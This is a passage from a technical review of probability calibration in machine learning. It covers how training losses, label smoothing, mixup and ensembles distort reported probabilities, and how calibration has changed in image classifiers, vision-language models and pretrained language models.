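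Fixed features may restrict Bayesian methods less than they seem to. *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues, 2026) starts from trained networks and compares treating only the last layer's weights as uncertain with treating all the weights as uncertain. The two approximations performed about equally well on regression, classification and language tasks. Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues suggest that the uncertainty comes from how the network uses its features, not from the features themselves. But the last layer in these experiments uses learned features, and widening a network would change those too.

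The closest experimental counterpart to the calibration peak comes from Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*. They trained all layers of small image networks on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, varying the width and keeping the data fixed. In one version, they replaced every training and test label with a random one of the ten classes. The correct prediction for any image is then 10% for each class, which gives a log loss of $\ln 10 \approx 2.303$.

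The networks' test loss peaked near the width at which they could first fit all the training labels, then fell again in wider networks. Cheng and Spiegel report an average log loss of 8.659 at the peak. Because the labels were random and unrelated to the images, even the best possible correction of the probabilities couldn't bring the loss below 2.303. In Berta and colleagues' terms, the whole excess of 6.356 is calibration error. The networks had no penalty on their weights, but the weights stayed finite because training stopped after 200,000 steps.

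Averaging also helped here. Cheng and Spiegel added noise to gradient descent so that the weights kept moving among plausible values, then averaged the predictions from eight such runs to approximate a Bayesian average. At the same width, the averaged predictions had a loss of 2.303, almost exactly the ideal. Averaging 16 ordinary networks shrank the peak but didn't remove it. *Fluctuations, Bias, Variance & Ensemble of Learners* (Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues, 2022) studies the same effect in solvable models, where averaging reduces the chance differences between predictors that contribute to double descent.

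Completely random labels are an extreme case, but the test loss of single networks still peaked when only 20% of the labels were randomised, and the Bayesian average still showed no pronounced peak. Here, though, part of the excess loss may come from worse discrimination, and the log loss alone doesn't show how much.

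## Training with a different loss

Training with log loss leads to the true probabilities if the model has the right form and enough data. Engineers often change the training objective by using another loss, softening the labels or blending training cases. Such a change can make the reported probabilities wrong even with unlimited data. The model's calibration error then has two parts, one from the changed objective and one from having only $n$ cases, which partly cancel when they have opposite signs.

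### What each loss reports at a true probability of 0.9

To isolate the effect of the loss, suppose the engineer has unlimited copies of one change to the payment server, 90% of them harmless. The label is $y=1$ for harmless and $y=-1$ for harmful. If the model can give this input any score $v$, training produces the score with the lowest expected loss.

Support vector machines, a type of classifier, use the hinge loss, $\max(0, 1-yv)$. Its expected value here is $0.9\max(0,1-v)+0.1\max(0,1+v)$, which is lowest at $v=1$. Training would pick the same score whether 60% or 99% of the copies were harmless, so the score shows only which outcome is more likely.

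The exponential loss, $e^{-yv}$, is common in boosting, which combines many weak classifiers. Here its expected value is lowest at $v=\tfrac12\ln 9\approx1.10$, half the true logit. Applying the ordinary sigmoid to this score gives a probability of 0.75.

Focal loss multiplies the log loss by $(1-q)^\gamma$, where $q$ is the probability given to the actual label, so cases the model already gets right count for less. Label smoothing keeps the log loss but changes the labels. With two classes and a smoothing of 0.1, the labels 0 and 1 become 0.05 and 0.95, and their average over the copies is $0.9\times0.95+0.1\times0.05=0.86$.

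| Loss | Best score | Sigmoid of the score | Function that recovers 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 2.20 | 0.90 | $\sigma(v)$ |
| Squared, $(1-yv)^2$ | 0.80 | 0.69 | $(1+v)/2$ |
| Hinge | 1 | 0.73 | none |
| Exponential | 1.10 | 0.75 | $\sigma(2v)$ |
| Focal, $\gamma=2$ | 0.82 | 0.69 | formula below |
| Logistic, smoothing 0.1 | 1.82 | 0.86 | $(\sigma(v)-0.05)/0.9$ |

The squared loss in the table compares the raw score with the label. If the engineer instead applies squared loss to the sigmoid of the score, the model reports 0.9 directly.

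### When a loss preserves probabilities

Each loss in the table depends only on the product $yv$, so we can write it as $\phi(yv)$. If the true probability is $\eta$, the expected loss is $\eta\,\phi(v)+(1-\eta)\,\phi(-v)$. At the minimum its slope is zero, so $\eta\,\phi'(v)=(1-\eta)\,\phi'(-v)$, and solving for $\eta$ gives

$$\eta=\frac{\phi'(-v)}{\phi'(v)+\phi'(-v)}.$$

A loss preserves probabilities if different values of $\eta$ lead to different scores. The formula then recovers $\eta$ from the score $v$. It gives $e^{v}/(e^{v}+e^{-v})=\sigma(2v)$ for the exponential loss and $(1+v)/2$ for the squared loss. Reid and Williamson (2009) prove in *Composite Binary Losses* that any other conversion is inconsistent, as long as the loss is smooth and has no flat stretches.

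The hinge loss has a corner at $v=1$, where its slope jumps from −1 to 0. A score of 1 is therefore the best for every true probability between 0.5 and 1, so the probability can't be recovered from the score. Rounding off the corner makes recovery possible in principle but difficult in practice. In one smooth approximation that Reid and Williamson study, with sharpness set to 10, true probabilities of 60% and 90% lead to scores of 0.93 and 1.21. A small error in the fitted score could easily hide that difference.

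A monitor trained with hinge loss gives the same score to changes that are 60% and 99% likely to be harmless, so an engineer can't use its scores to decide which of them to check by hand. Reid and Williamson prove that minimizing a loss puts predictions on the correct side of every probability threshold only if the loss is strictly proper, meaning that only reporting the true probability minimizes the expected loss. The same condition applies to any objective that depends on reported probabilities, including the rewards used to train language models.

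Recovering the probabilities corrects only the error that comes from the loss. *Consistency and Finite Sample Behavior of Binary Class Probability Estimation* (2019) shows that, under some additional assumptions, strictly proper losses give estimates that converge to the true probabilities as the amount of data grows. With a finite sample, the recovered probabilities can still be overconfident.

### Focal loss and label smoothing lower confidence by design

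Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020), in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, derive the function that undoes focal loss. If the model reports $q$ in a two-class problem, the true probability is

$$\eta=\frac{h(q)}{h(q)+h(1-q)},\qquad h(q)=\frac{q}{(1-q)^\gamma-\gamma(1-q)^{\gamma-1}q\ln q}.$$

Charoenphakdee and colleagues prove that with two classes, the ideal focal-loss model is underconfident except when the true probability of the more likely class is 50% or 100%. When that probability is 0.9, the model reports about 0.77 with $\gamma=1$, 0.69 with $\gamma=2$, and 0.65 with $\gamma=3$.

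With more than two classes, a model that minimizes the expected focal loss is always underconfident when its highest probability is above one half, but it can be overconfident when that probability is low. For example, suppose the model gives 5% to the most likely of 1,000 classes and divides the rest equally among the others. With $\gamma=2$, the true probability of that class is about 4.3%.

For two classes and $\gamma=2$, focal loss has almost the same effect as dividing the true logit by 2.7, so temperature scaling would nearly undo it. Temperature scaling doesn't always work with more classes. In a simulation with three classes, Charoenphakdee and colleagues found that it left a large gap between the reported and true probabilities, while their formula removed almost all of the gap.

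Label smoothing has a simpler effect. With $K$ classes and smoothing $\varepsilon$, it changes a true probability $\eta$ to $(1-\varepsilon)\eta+\varepsilon/K$. With two classes and $\varepsilon=0.1$, 60% becomes 59% and certainty becomes 95%. Some papers divide the whole $\varepsilon$ among the wrong classes, which changes a true 90% to 82%. *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) writes the smoothed loss as the ordinary log loss plus a penalty for moving away from equal probabilities, with weight $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$, or one ninth when $\varepsilon=0.1$.

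### Why a distorting loss can improve calibration

Label smoothing stops the weights from growing without limit, as they do under log loss when a model can fit every training label. With a smoothing of 0.1, the loss on each training case is lowest at a logit of 2.94 in favour of its label, which corresponds to 95% confidence, and rises at larger logits.

On separable data, focal loss slows the growth of the weights but does not bound it. Once the model gives a training case's label a probability of 95%, the gradient pushing up that label's logit is about 136 times smaller under focal loss with $\gamma=2$ than under log loss. In the long run, the weights grow about a third as fast as they do under log loss.

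Both methods can therefore bring an overconfident model closer to calibration. But the distortion depends only on $\gamma$ or $\varepsilon$, while the overconfidence from limited data shrinks as the dataset grows. A value of $\gamma$ or $\varepsilon$ that offsets the overconfidence on one dataset can be too large for a bigger one.

We can see this in the logistic model with a true weight vector of length 2.24. Suppose, as a rough approximation, that focal loss with $\gamma=2$ divides the logits from log-loss training by 2.7 regardless of the amount of data.

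| Cases per weight | True frequency at a stated 90%, log loss | Same, with logits divided by 2.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 69% | 90% |
| 10 | 81% | 98% |
| Unlimited | 90% | 99.7% |

With five cases per weight, the two errors cancel almost exactly. With ten, the model is already underconfident by eight points.

Charoenphakdee and colleagues tested this on image classifiers by varying the size of the network and the amount of data. On the full CIFAR-10 training set, the exponent with the lowest ECE was 0 for an 8-layer network, 1 for a 20-layer network and 2 for a 110-layer network. When they trained the 110-layer network on a tenth of the images, the best exponent rose to 3. Larger networks and less data both needed more built-in underconfidence, as the cancellation predicts.

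The recovery formula removes the underconfidence that focal loss adds, so it provides another test. On SVHN, a larger set of house-number photographs, applying the formula improved calibration. On CIFAR-10 it worsened the 110-layer network's calibration, probably because the underconfidence it removed had been offsetting the network's overconfidence. In additional experiments on 30 datasets, focal loss did worse than log loss on most of them, and applying the formula made the two comparable.

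### Mixup and its high-dimensional theorem

Mixup trains a model on blended pairs of training examples. It draws a random proportion $\lambda$ and mixes the two inputs and their labels in that proportion, so an image that is 70% cat and 30% dog is labeled 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog. *On Mixup Training* (2019) found that mixup improved the calibration of deep networks, an effect that earlier work on mixup hadn't examined.

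Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2021), in *When and How Mixup Improves Calibration*, prove that it can help in high dimensions. Their theorem has several conditions:

- The two classes are equally common, and their inputs form spherical Gaussian clouds of known spread $s$, centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$. The length of $\mu$ stays below a constant.
- The classifier doesn't minimise a loss. Its weight vector is the average of $y_i x_i$ over the training cases, and it converts scores to probabilities with the formula that would be correct if this average equalled $\mu$.
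- The number of inputs $d$ and the number of cases $n$ are both large, and $d/n$ lies between two positive constants.

Under these conditions, the theorem shows that for some distribution of $\lambda$, though not necessarily every one, mixup lowers the ECE with probability approaching one. A companion theorem shows that when $d/n$ is close enough to zero, mixup makes calibration worse for any fixed distribution of $\lambda$ from the usual family.

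The reason is easy to see in this model. Averaging over all pairs of training cases multiplies the weight vector by

$$c=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\lambda^2+(1-\lambda)^2\bigr],$$

apart from a term that vanishes as $n$ grows. The factor $c$ lies between one half and one, and it is two thirds if $\lambda$ is uniform between 0 and 1. Mixup therefore only shortens the weights, without changing their direction.

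Without mixup, the weights are too long because sampling noise adds about $s^2 d/n$ to their squared length. This makes the logits too large by a factor of $1+s^2d/(n\|\mu\|^2)$. The next table compares this excess with the shrinkage from uniform mixing when $\|\mu\|=s=1$.

| $d/n$ | True frequency at a stated 90%, no mixup | Same, with mixup |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 81% | 90% |
| 0.05 | 89% | 96% |

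Mixup with uniform mixing calibrates the model exactly at $d/n=0.5$. With ten times as much data, the model is overconfident by only one point without mixup and underconfident by six points with it.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that, when the classes are far enough apart, introducing a little mixup lowers the ECE more steeply at higher $d/n$. They extend the main result to inputs that are an unknown transformation of Gaussian data, provided the model can approximately invert the transformation. They show that mixup still helps on test data whose class centres have moved, up to a limit that depends on $d/n$.

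They say the benefit grows with the model's capacity, but their classifier has one weight per input, so the theorem doesn't show whether the benefit comes from extra parameters or extra inputs. In their experiments, they varied only the parameters, training fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 10 to 3,000 units per layer in one series and different depths in another. Mixup lowered the ECE of the larger networks and sometimes raised that of the smaller ones, which is consistent with the theorem but doesn't follow from it.

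### Several corrections can add up to underconfidence

Averaging the predictions of several networks also lowers confidence, because the networks disagree on some cases. In 2020, two groups of researchers found that combining this averaging with mixup can make calibration worse.

Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, trained networks on only 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Mixup reduced the ECE of a single network from 20.7 to 7.0 percentage points. Averaging the predictions of 30 mixup networks improved accuracy by about four points over a single mixup network but raised the ECE to 13.9, because the averaged predictions were underconfident. Fitting one temperature to the averaged predictions on 50 held-out images reduced the ECE to 3.3.

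Rahaman and Thiery also isolated the effect of averaging by leaving out mixup and training on all 50,000 images in the CIFAR-100 training set. The individual networks were overconfident, with an ECE of 9.8 points, and averaging them reduced it to 5.9. But when they first corrected each network so that it was nearly calibrated, with an ECE of 2.1, averaging raised the ECE to 13.2.

Wen, Jerfel and colleagues found the same pattern in more accurate models trained on the full datasets (*Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration*, 2020). Their baseline was an ensemble trained on distorted images with unchanged labels.

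| Training | ECE, CIFAR-10 | ECE, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline ensemble | 1.02% | 2.96% |
| With mixup added | 1.71% | 4.19% |
| With mixup only for overconfident classes | 0.45% | 2.35% |

The method in the last row compares confidence with accuracy on held-out images after each pass through the training data. It then applies mixup only to the classes where confidence is too high, which are mostly difficult ones such as cats and dogs. Wen and colleagues found that combining label smoothing with ensembles also harmed calibration, especially at a smoothing of 0.2 or more.

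Whether mixup improves calibration also depends on the test data. It made networks underconfident on ordinary images, but on artificially corrupted CIFAR-100 images, where networks tend to be overconfident, adding it to the baseline reduced the average ECE from 7.1% to 4.8%.

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) ran a larger comparison with more realistic changes in the data. For *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, they trained 420 models on eight tasks, including mammography, chest X-rays and wildlife photographs. They compared log loss, focal loss, label smoothing, a penalty on confident predictions, and label smoothing combined with the penalty. The combination gave the best calibrated raw probabilities when the test data came from, for example, a different scanner or hospital. The researchers kept each method's strength the same on every task,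 because engineers can't tune a method on a shift they haven't seen.

Roschewitz and colleagues also found that improving calibration on shifted data often made it worse on data like the training set. We would expect this if these methods mainly lower confidence by a roughly constant amount. The special training methods were unnecessary when the researchers corrected the probabilities after training. An engineer who has held-out data can therefore train with ordinary log loss and correct the probabilities afterward.

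Label smoothing is still used where overconfidence is the main concern. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) and *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) both consider it for language models. *FedLAS* (2026) proposes a method that estimates during training whether the network is overconfident or underconfident on each example and adjusts the smoothing to match, without held-out data. This addresses the weakness of a fixed setting, but the method must judge overconfidence from the training examples, which is difficult when the network can memorise their labels.

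### A small error that more data can't remove

Even a proper loss leaves an error if no setting of the model's weights gives the true probabilities. Different proper losses then lead to different trade-offs between errors. For example, log loss penalises a small error near 99% about 25 times as heavily as the same error near 50%, while squared loss penalises both equally.

Clarté and colleagues, for example, fit a sigmoid to labels that follow a Gaussian (probit) link. With almost no penalty, a noise level of $\tau=2$ and a stated probability of 75%, the calibration error falls as the number of cases per input increases, then levels off at about 0.0011. The error instead goes to zero when the fitted link matches the one that generated the labels, as in Bai and colleagues' results.

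With unlimited data, the fitted weights point in the true direction, so the angle drops out of the formula for the calibration error:

$$\Delta_p=p-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sigma^{-1}(p)}{\tau\|\hat w\|}\right).$$

The log loss is lowest when $\|\hat w\|$ is about 0.82. The sigmoid then follows the probit curve closely in the middle, where most cases lie, but approaches 100% too slowly.

| Stated probability | Calibration error with unlimited data |
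|---|---|
| 60% | +0.2 points |
| 75% | +0.1 points |
| 90% | −1.0 points |
| 99% | −0.7 points |

The model is slightly overconfident at 75% but underconfident at 90%, where the error is about nine times as large. The error at 90% matters little on average, because fewer than 1% of cases reach that confidence. It could matter more to someone who acts only on very confident predictions, since events given a 99% probability fail to occur about once in 400 cases instead of once in 100.

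At 75%, the mismatch is tiny compared with the usual effect of limited data. For a logistic model whose true weight vector has length 1, Bai and colleagues' formula gives an error of about $1.4\,d/n$ at that level, which is still 0.0014 with 1,000 cases per input. But Clarté and colleagues expect some mismatch in most real data, where nobody knows the true link, so they don't expect the calibration error on such data to vanish as the dataset grows.

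## Image classifiers from 2017 to today

The exact models predict that a classifier will be overconfident when it fits its training labels and its weights are only weakly restrained, and underconfident when a penalty or a modified loss restrains the weights too much. Image classifiers have shown both errors since 2017, roughly in that order.

### The 2017 measurements

In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class tasks. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the much larger networks of their day were poorly calibrated. A 32-layer Wide ResNet correctly classified 72% of the test images in CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 15 percentage points, so if it was overconfident at every confidence level, its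 average confidence was about 87%. LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s, classified 55% of the same images correctly, but its ECE was below five points.

| Network | Test set | Training images | Error rate | ECE | ECE as a share of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, 5 layers | CIFAR-100 | 45,000 | 44.9% | 4.9% | 11% |
| ResNet, 110 layers | CIFAR-100 | 45,000 | 27.8% | 16.5% | 59% |
| ResNet, 110 layers | CIFAR-10 | 45,000 | 6.2% | 4.6% | 74% |
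| ResNet, 152 layers | ImageNet | 1.3 million | 22.3% | 5.5% | 25% |
| ResNet, 152 layers | SVHN | 598,388 | 2.0% | 0.4% | 22% |

A network that fit every training label and trained forever would have an ECE equal to its error rate, so its value in the last column would be 100%. The ResNets trained on 45,000 images reached more than 50%. Those trained on house numbers (SVHN) or on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, reached only about 25%. Their larger training sets plausibly explain the gap, although the images and the number of classes differ too.

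### Depth, width and weight decay

Guo and colleagues then used CIFAR-100 to separately vary the depth of a ResNet with 64 filters per layer and the number of filters per layer in a 14-layer ResNet. ECE rose substantially as either increased. The researchers suggest the cause is the same as in separable logistic regression, where higher confidence keeps lowering the training loss, but say they can't claim causality.

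The random features model only partly matches the results of Guo and colleagues. With a small fixed penalty, its overconfidence falls again once the model is large enough to fit every label, and they report no such fall. The networks in their experiments learn their features, so a wider one may reach a low training loss and large logits sooner, whereas a wider random features model only has more random features to combine. The exact models also have no counterpart to batch normalization, which standardizes the signals inside a network during training. Batch normalization raised the ECE of a six-layer network while slightly improving its accuracy.

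Theory better predicts the effect of weight decay, which is a ridge penalty on a network's weights. In a 110-layer ResNet, stronger weight decay kept improving calibration well past the point where accuracy was best. The linear models show the same pattern when most inputs are about equally informative. They also predict that too strong a penalty makes the model underconfident, so ECE should eventually rise again. Guo and colleagues saw only a slight rise at the strongest settings and thought it might be an artefact. In *Calibration Bottleneck*, Wang and Zhang (2024) found that ECE does rise in an 18-layer ResNet once weight decay passes a certain strength.

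Wang and Zhang also found that the ECE remaining after temperature scaling kept rising as they strengthened weight decay, which the linear models don't predict. In the linear examples, rescaling removes nearly all of the calibration error, whatever the direction of the weights. To find the cause, they fitted a linear classifier to the features from each hidden layer. Features from layer 17 gave about the same accuracy as those from layer 15, but much worse calibration after rescaling. They suggest that the top layers compress the features too much, which can't happen in a model whose features are fixed.

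### Newer architectures

The 2017 results suggested that networks would become less calibrated as they became more accurate. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, tested this on 180 models from 16 families, using ImageNet and other datasets of similar scale. Two of the most accurate families, the Vision Transformer (ViT) and the MLP-Mixer, were also among the best calibrated. Both cut an image into patches. ViT learns which patches to combine, while the MLP-Mixer combines them with ordinary fully connected layers. Neither uses convolutions, the small sliding filters of a ResNet. Most models were still slightly overconfident on ordinary ImageNet images.

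Size didn't explain the difference between families. Within most families, larger models were more accurate but slightly less calibrated. For example, one ViT had an error rate of 19.4% and an ECE of 1.0 point, while a larger one had an error rate of 11.8% and an ECE of 1.7 points. Such small differences are hard to measure. Minderer and colleagues used 100 bins of 400 images each. In a bin that size where 90% of predictions are correct, chance alone produces an average gap of about 1.2 points between confidence and accuracy. For BiT, a family of ResNets, ECE rose or fell with accuracy depending on the number of bins.

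The amount of pretraining data didn't explain the difference either. Minderer and colleagues compared BiT models pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images. After temperature scaling, the smallest model's ECE was 1.85, 1.82 and 1.85 points respectively. The exact models make this less surprising, because their $n$ counts labelled cases for the task itself. All the BiT models were fine-tuned on the same 1.3 million ImageNet images, so extra pretraining data could help only by improving the features.

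Minderer and colleagues concluded that architecture is a major determinant of calibration, mainly because size and pretraining couldn't account for the differences between model families. But the families also differed in how they were trained. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, 2023) examined 523 ImageNet classifiers and found that a subset of ViTs gave the best uncertainty estimates, judged by ECE and several other measures. Networks trained by distillation, that is, to imitate another network's outputs, consistently did better than those trained in the ordinary way or pretrained on a larger dataset. Theory suggests one reason is that matching the other network's probabilities doesn't require unlimited logits if those probabilities stay below 100%.

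A newer architecture doesn't prevent overconfidence when a network fits a small training set. In *A Uniform Confidence Phenomenon in Deep Learning and its Implications for Calibration*, Chidambaram and Ge (2023) trained five architectures, including MLP-Mixer and ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design, on 5,000 images until each network made no training errors. They then added random changes to each training image and measured the average probability the network gave its original label. The probability stayed close to 100% for changes as large as 20–30% of the distance to the nearest image with a different label. This held for all five architectures, even when the labels were random.

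If a test image falls in such a region around a training image of another class, the model gives the wrong answer with almost complete confidence. The experiment may exaggerate how often this happens, because it takes steps in random directions from the training images. Each image has 3,072 numbers, so a random step of length 1 moves only about 1/55 along any particular direction. A linear model's confidence would also change little under such steps. Chidambaram and Ge prove that if networks have these regions, then for many data distributions with overlapping classes, even the best possible temperature can't fix their calibration, but a training loss based on mixup can avoid the problem.

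### The calibration generalization gap

If neither size nor architecture determines calibration, the match between the network and its training data might. Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, study this by measuring ECE on the training images as well as on new ones:

$$\text{test ECE} \le \text{training ECE} + |\text{test ECE} - \text{training ECE}|.$$

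The inequality is always true. The last term is the calibration generalization gap, and Carrell and colleagues make two empirical claims about networks trained with log loss (also called cross-entropy):

1. The training ECE is close to zero, even early in training when the network still misclassifies many training images.
2. The calibration generalization gap is at most the difference between the test error rate and the training error rate.

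Together, they imply that a network with 2% error on its training images and 10% error on new ones has a test ECE of at most about eight points.

The training result probably has the same cause as the calibration slope of 1 in logistic regression, since gradient descent can rescale all of a network's logits by scaling the last layer's weights. In a related result, Futami and Nitanda (2025) prove in *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error* that the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's predictions controls the smooth calibration error on the training data. They also bound this error on new data by its training value plus a generalization gap, and give conditions under which boosted trees and two-layer networks are both accurate and calibrated.

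If a network is calibrated on its training images, its average confidence on them equals its training accuracy. If it is overconfident on new images, its ECE on them is its average confidence minus its test accuracy. The bound on the gap therefore holds exactly when the network is, on average, no more confident on new images than on training images. This must be true once the network fits every training label with nearly 100% confidence. The bound is more informative earlier in training, when it also held for all the architectures that Carrell and colleagues tested, including ResNets, ViTs and MLP-Mixers.

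Both claims have exceptions, and Carrell and colleagues leave open exactly when the claims hold. Their experiments used log loss with little or no weight decay and no data augmentation. The first claim fails under label smoothing or a ridge penalty. For example, with ten classes and label smoothing of 0.1, a network that reaches the lowest possible training loss classifies every training image correctly with 91% confidence, so its training ECE is nine percentage points.

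### Repeated images and fresh images

Carrell and colleagues needed far more images than CIFAR-10 contains to test the role of the data, so they used the cars and trucks from CIFAR-5m, a set of about six million synthetic images from a generative model trained on CIFAR-10. They trained one ViT for 100 passes over the same 10,000 images, and another on 10,000 fresh images for each pass, a million in all.

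The two networks had similar test ECEs until about the 500th batch of images. After that, the ECE of the network trained on repeated images rose nearly to its test error rate, while the ECE of the network trained on fresh images went to zero. The second network's ECE was at most about five points, even while it still made many errors.

Carrell and colleagues call the network trained on repeated images overparameterized and the one trained on new images in every batch underparameterized, although both have the same architecture. The difference is whether the network can memorise labels. When every batch is new, fitting past images reduces the loss on later batches only if the fit carries over to new images. Training then lowers the expected log loss over the whole population, as it would in the exact models with unlimited data. To judge the risk of overconfidence from a network's parameter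 count, an engineer therefore also needs to know how often training repeated each example.

In another experiment, they trained on between 500 and 10,000 images, for 100 passes each time. The final test ECE rose almost linearly with the test error rate, much as separable logistic regression predicts. The results were similar with all ten classes. The main difference from the exact logistic models is label noise. Those models assume that labels are partly random, but here a large classifier labelled the synthetic images, so two identical images would always have the same label.

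### Calibration worsens while accuracy improves

Carrell and colleagues also followed one ViT through training on repeated images. By batch 608, it still misclassified more than 20% of new images, but its ECE was below five points. Test error then kept falling while test ECE rose. By batch 992, most predictions had at least 90% confidence. By batch 4,032, training error and training ECE were close to zero, and test ECE had almost reached the test error rate.

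Guo and colleagues found that a 110-layer ResNet's log loss on CIFAR-100 test images rose late in training while its error rate fell from 29% to 27%. Berta and colleagues likewise found that calibration error and refinement error reached their minimums at different times when training an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10.

The theory of early stopping correctly predicts that the probabilities become too extreme. In the linear simulation by Wu and colleagues, accuracy also fell late in training, so stopping early improved both accuracy and calibration. But in these networks, accuracy kept improving, probably because the networks were still learning better features and had fewer random labels to fit. Stopping early enough for good calibration would have made them less accurate.

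### Recent ImageNet classifiers are underconfident

More recent ImageNet classifiers tend to be underconfident on images like those in their training set. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) compared three designs from 2022 and 2023 (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older ones (ResNet, ViT and Swin Transformer), and found that all three newer models were underconfident. ConvNeXt classified 86.2% of images correctly and had an ECE of 9.4 points. If it was underconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was about 77%. The ViT was less accurate, at 81.8%, but had a lower ECE of 3.8 points.

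Hekler and colleagues list architecture, pretraining data, data augmentation and regularization as possible causes, but didn't isolate the cause. Large-scale pretraining can't be the whole explanation, because the ViT also had it. Label smoothing and mixed labels are more likely causes, since both lower confidence by design. In 2021, Minderer and colleagues found one strongly underconfident family, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, which was also the only one in their study trained with label smoothing. When they trained a similar network with different amounts of smoothing, more smoothing made it less confident.

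The size of the error fits this explanation. With 1,000 classes, label smoothing of 0.1 multiplies the top probability by about 0.9. An otherwise calibrated model with 86.2% accuracy would then be underconfident by 8.6 points on average, close to ConvNeXt's 9.4. The match may be a coincidence, because other parts of training also affect confidence.

Underconfident models can seem robust when the test images change. Hekler and colleagues tested the models on ImageNet-V2, a newer collection of photographs on which all of them made more errors. The ECE of the newer models fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points, while that of the older models rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points. Changes in the data usually push models toward overconfidence, and in the newer models this offset part of the initial underconfidence. Minderer and colleagues had warned that underconfident models aren't better calibrated in general, because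 their confidence suits only a particular amount of change.

The effect disappeared when Hekler and colleagues retrained the models for medical images. They gave each network a new final layer and trained all its weights on the new data. On artificially corrupted photographs of skin lesions, ECE again rose with the error rate, even for ConvNeXt and BEiT. Hekler and colleagues conclude that the models' robustness on ImageNet came from training rather than architecture. A hospital that fine-tunes one of these networks therefore shouldn't expect it to stay underconfident.

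### Vision-language models

CLIP and similar models learn to match images with captions. They classify an image by comparing it with a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", so they need no labelled examples of those classes. The exact models are harder to apply here because they assume that training and testing involve the same classes.

Minderer and colleagues found CLIP well calibrated for its accuracy, but *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) reports that some versions of CLIP had a higher ECE than ordinary classifiers. It also reports that calibration depends strongly on the source and amount of training data.

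Whether a model like CLIP is overconfident or underconfident also depends on how the user converts its similarities into probabilities. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.3 to the right class and 0.2 to each of nine others. If the user treats these numbers as logits, the top probability is 11%. Multiplying them by 30 first raises it to 69%. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) finds that CLIP and a similar model, SigLIP, are underconfident when raw similarities serve as logits. Ordinary classifiers typically become somewhat overconfident when the data change.

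Vision-language models that answer in text tend to be overconfident when they state their confidence in words. In *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025), most instruction-tuned models and text-based reasoning models had an ECE above 25 points in most settings. Models that also reason with images did better.

Fine-tuning can make the same model overconfident or underconfident. Prompt tuning adapts CLIP to a task by adjusting only the text input for the classes. *Understanding and Mitigating Miscalibration in Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (2024) tested two versions on photographs of cars, leaving some car models out of the tuning. The standard version stayed calibrated on the classes used for tuning but was overconfident on the new ones. The other version, which penalized moving away from the original prompts, was underconfident on the tuned classes and calibrated on the new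 ones. The penalty lowered confidence on both groups, as a ridge penalty does, but neither version was calibrated on both.

*Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) and *M-PFT* (2026) both find that the same models are underconfident on the classes they were tuned on and overconfident on new ones. An engineer who tested such a model only on the tuned classes would conclude that it was underconfident. Raising its confidence to correct this would make it even more overconfident on new classes.

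## Language models trained only to predict text

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers pretrain a base model by adjusting its weights to lower the average log loss on the actual next tokens in a huge collection of text. Most people only use models that have also gone through post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that turn a base model into an assistant. Base models have billions of parameters, yet their probabilities are usually close to the true frequencies.

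### More text than the model can memorise

Even billions of parameters can be few relative to a language model's training data. Meta trained Llama 3.1, a family of open models from 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 tokens per parameter for the 8-billion-parameter version and 210 for the 70-billion version. Alibaba trained Qwen3, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, or 9,000 per parameter for its 4-billion version. The random features model begins to fit every training label at about two cases per parameter. At 16 bits per parameter, the 8-billion Llama model can store only one bit for every 117 training tokens. It can't fit every training label, so it isn't overparameterized for its training text.

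These ratios overstate the amount of data, because tokens aren't independent samples. Neighbouring tokens share a topic and an author, and web pages contain text copied from other pages. It is unknown how many tokens amount to one independent sample, but if it took 100, the 8-billion model would have 19 independent samples per parameter and the 70-billion model only two.

A better argument is that a base model's training loss should be close to its test loss. Developers train a base model on most of its text only once or a few times. The model's loss on a new batch of text, measured before the weights are updated, also estimates its loss on unseen text. The network that Carrell and colleagues trained on fresh images was in the same situation, and it stayed nearly calibrated. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* also notes that developers of language models watch the test loss and stop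 before it rises, while developers of image classifiers often keep training because accuracy is still improving.

### No easy way left to lower the loss

A test loss close to the training loss doesn't guarantee calibration. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) identify the additional condition needed. In the exact version of their result, a predictor is perfectly calibrated if and only if no adjustment of its reported probabilities lowers a strictly proper loss. If events given 90% happen 75% of the time, replacing every 90% with 75% lowers the loss. If every reported probability already matches the true frequency, no replacement lowers the loss, by the definition of a proper loss. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues trace this result to work by Foster and Vohra in 1998.

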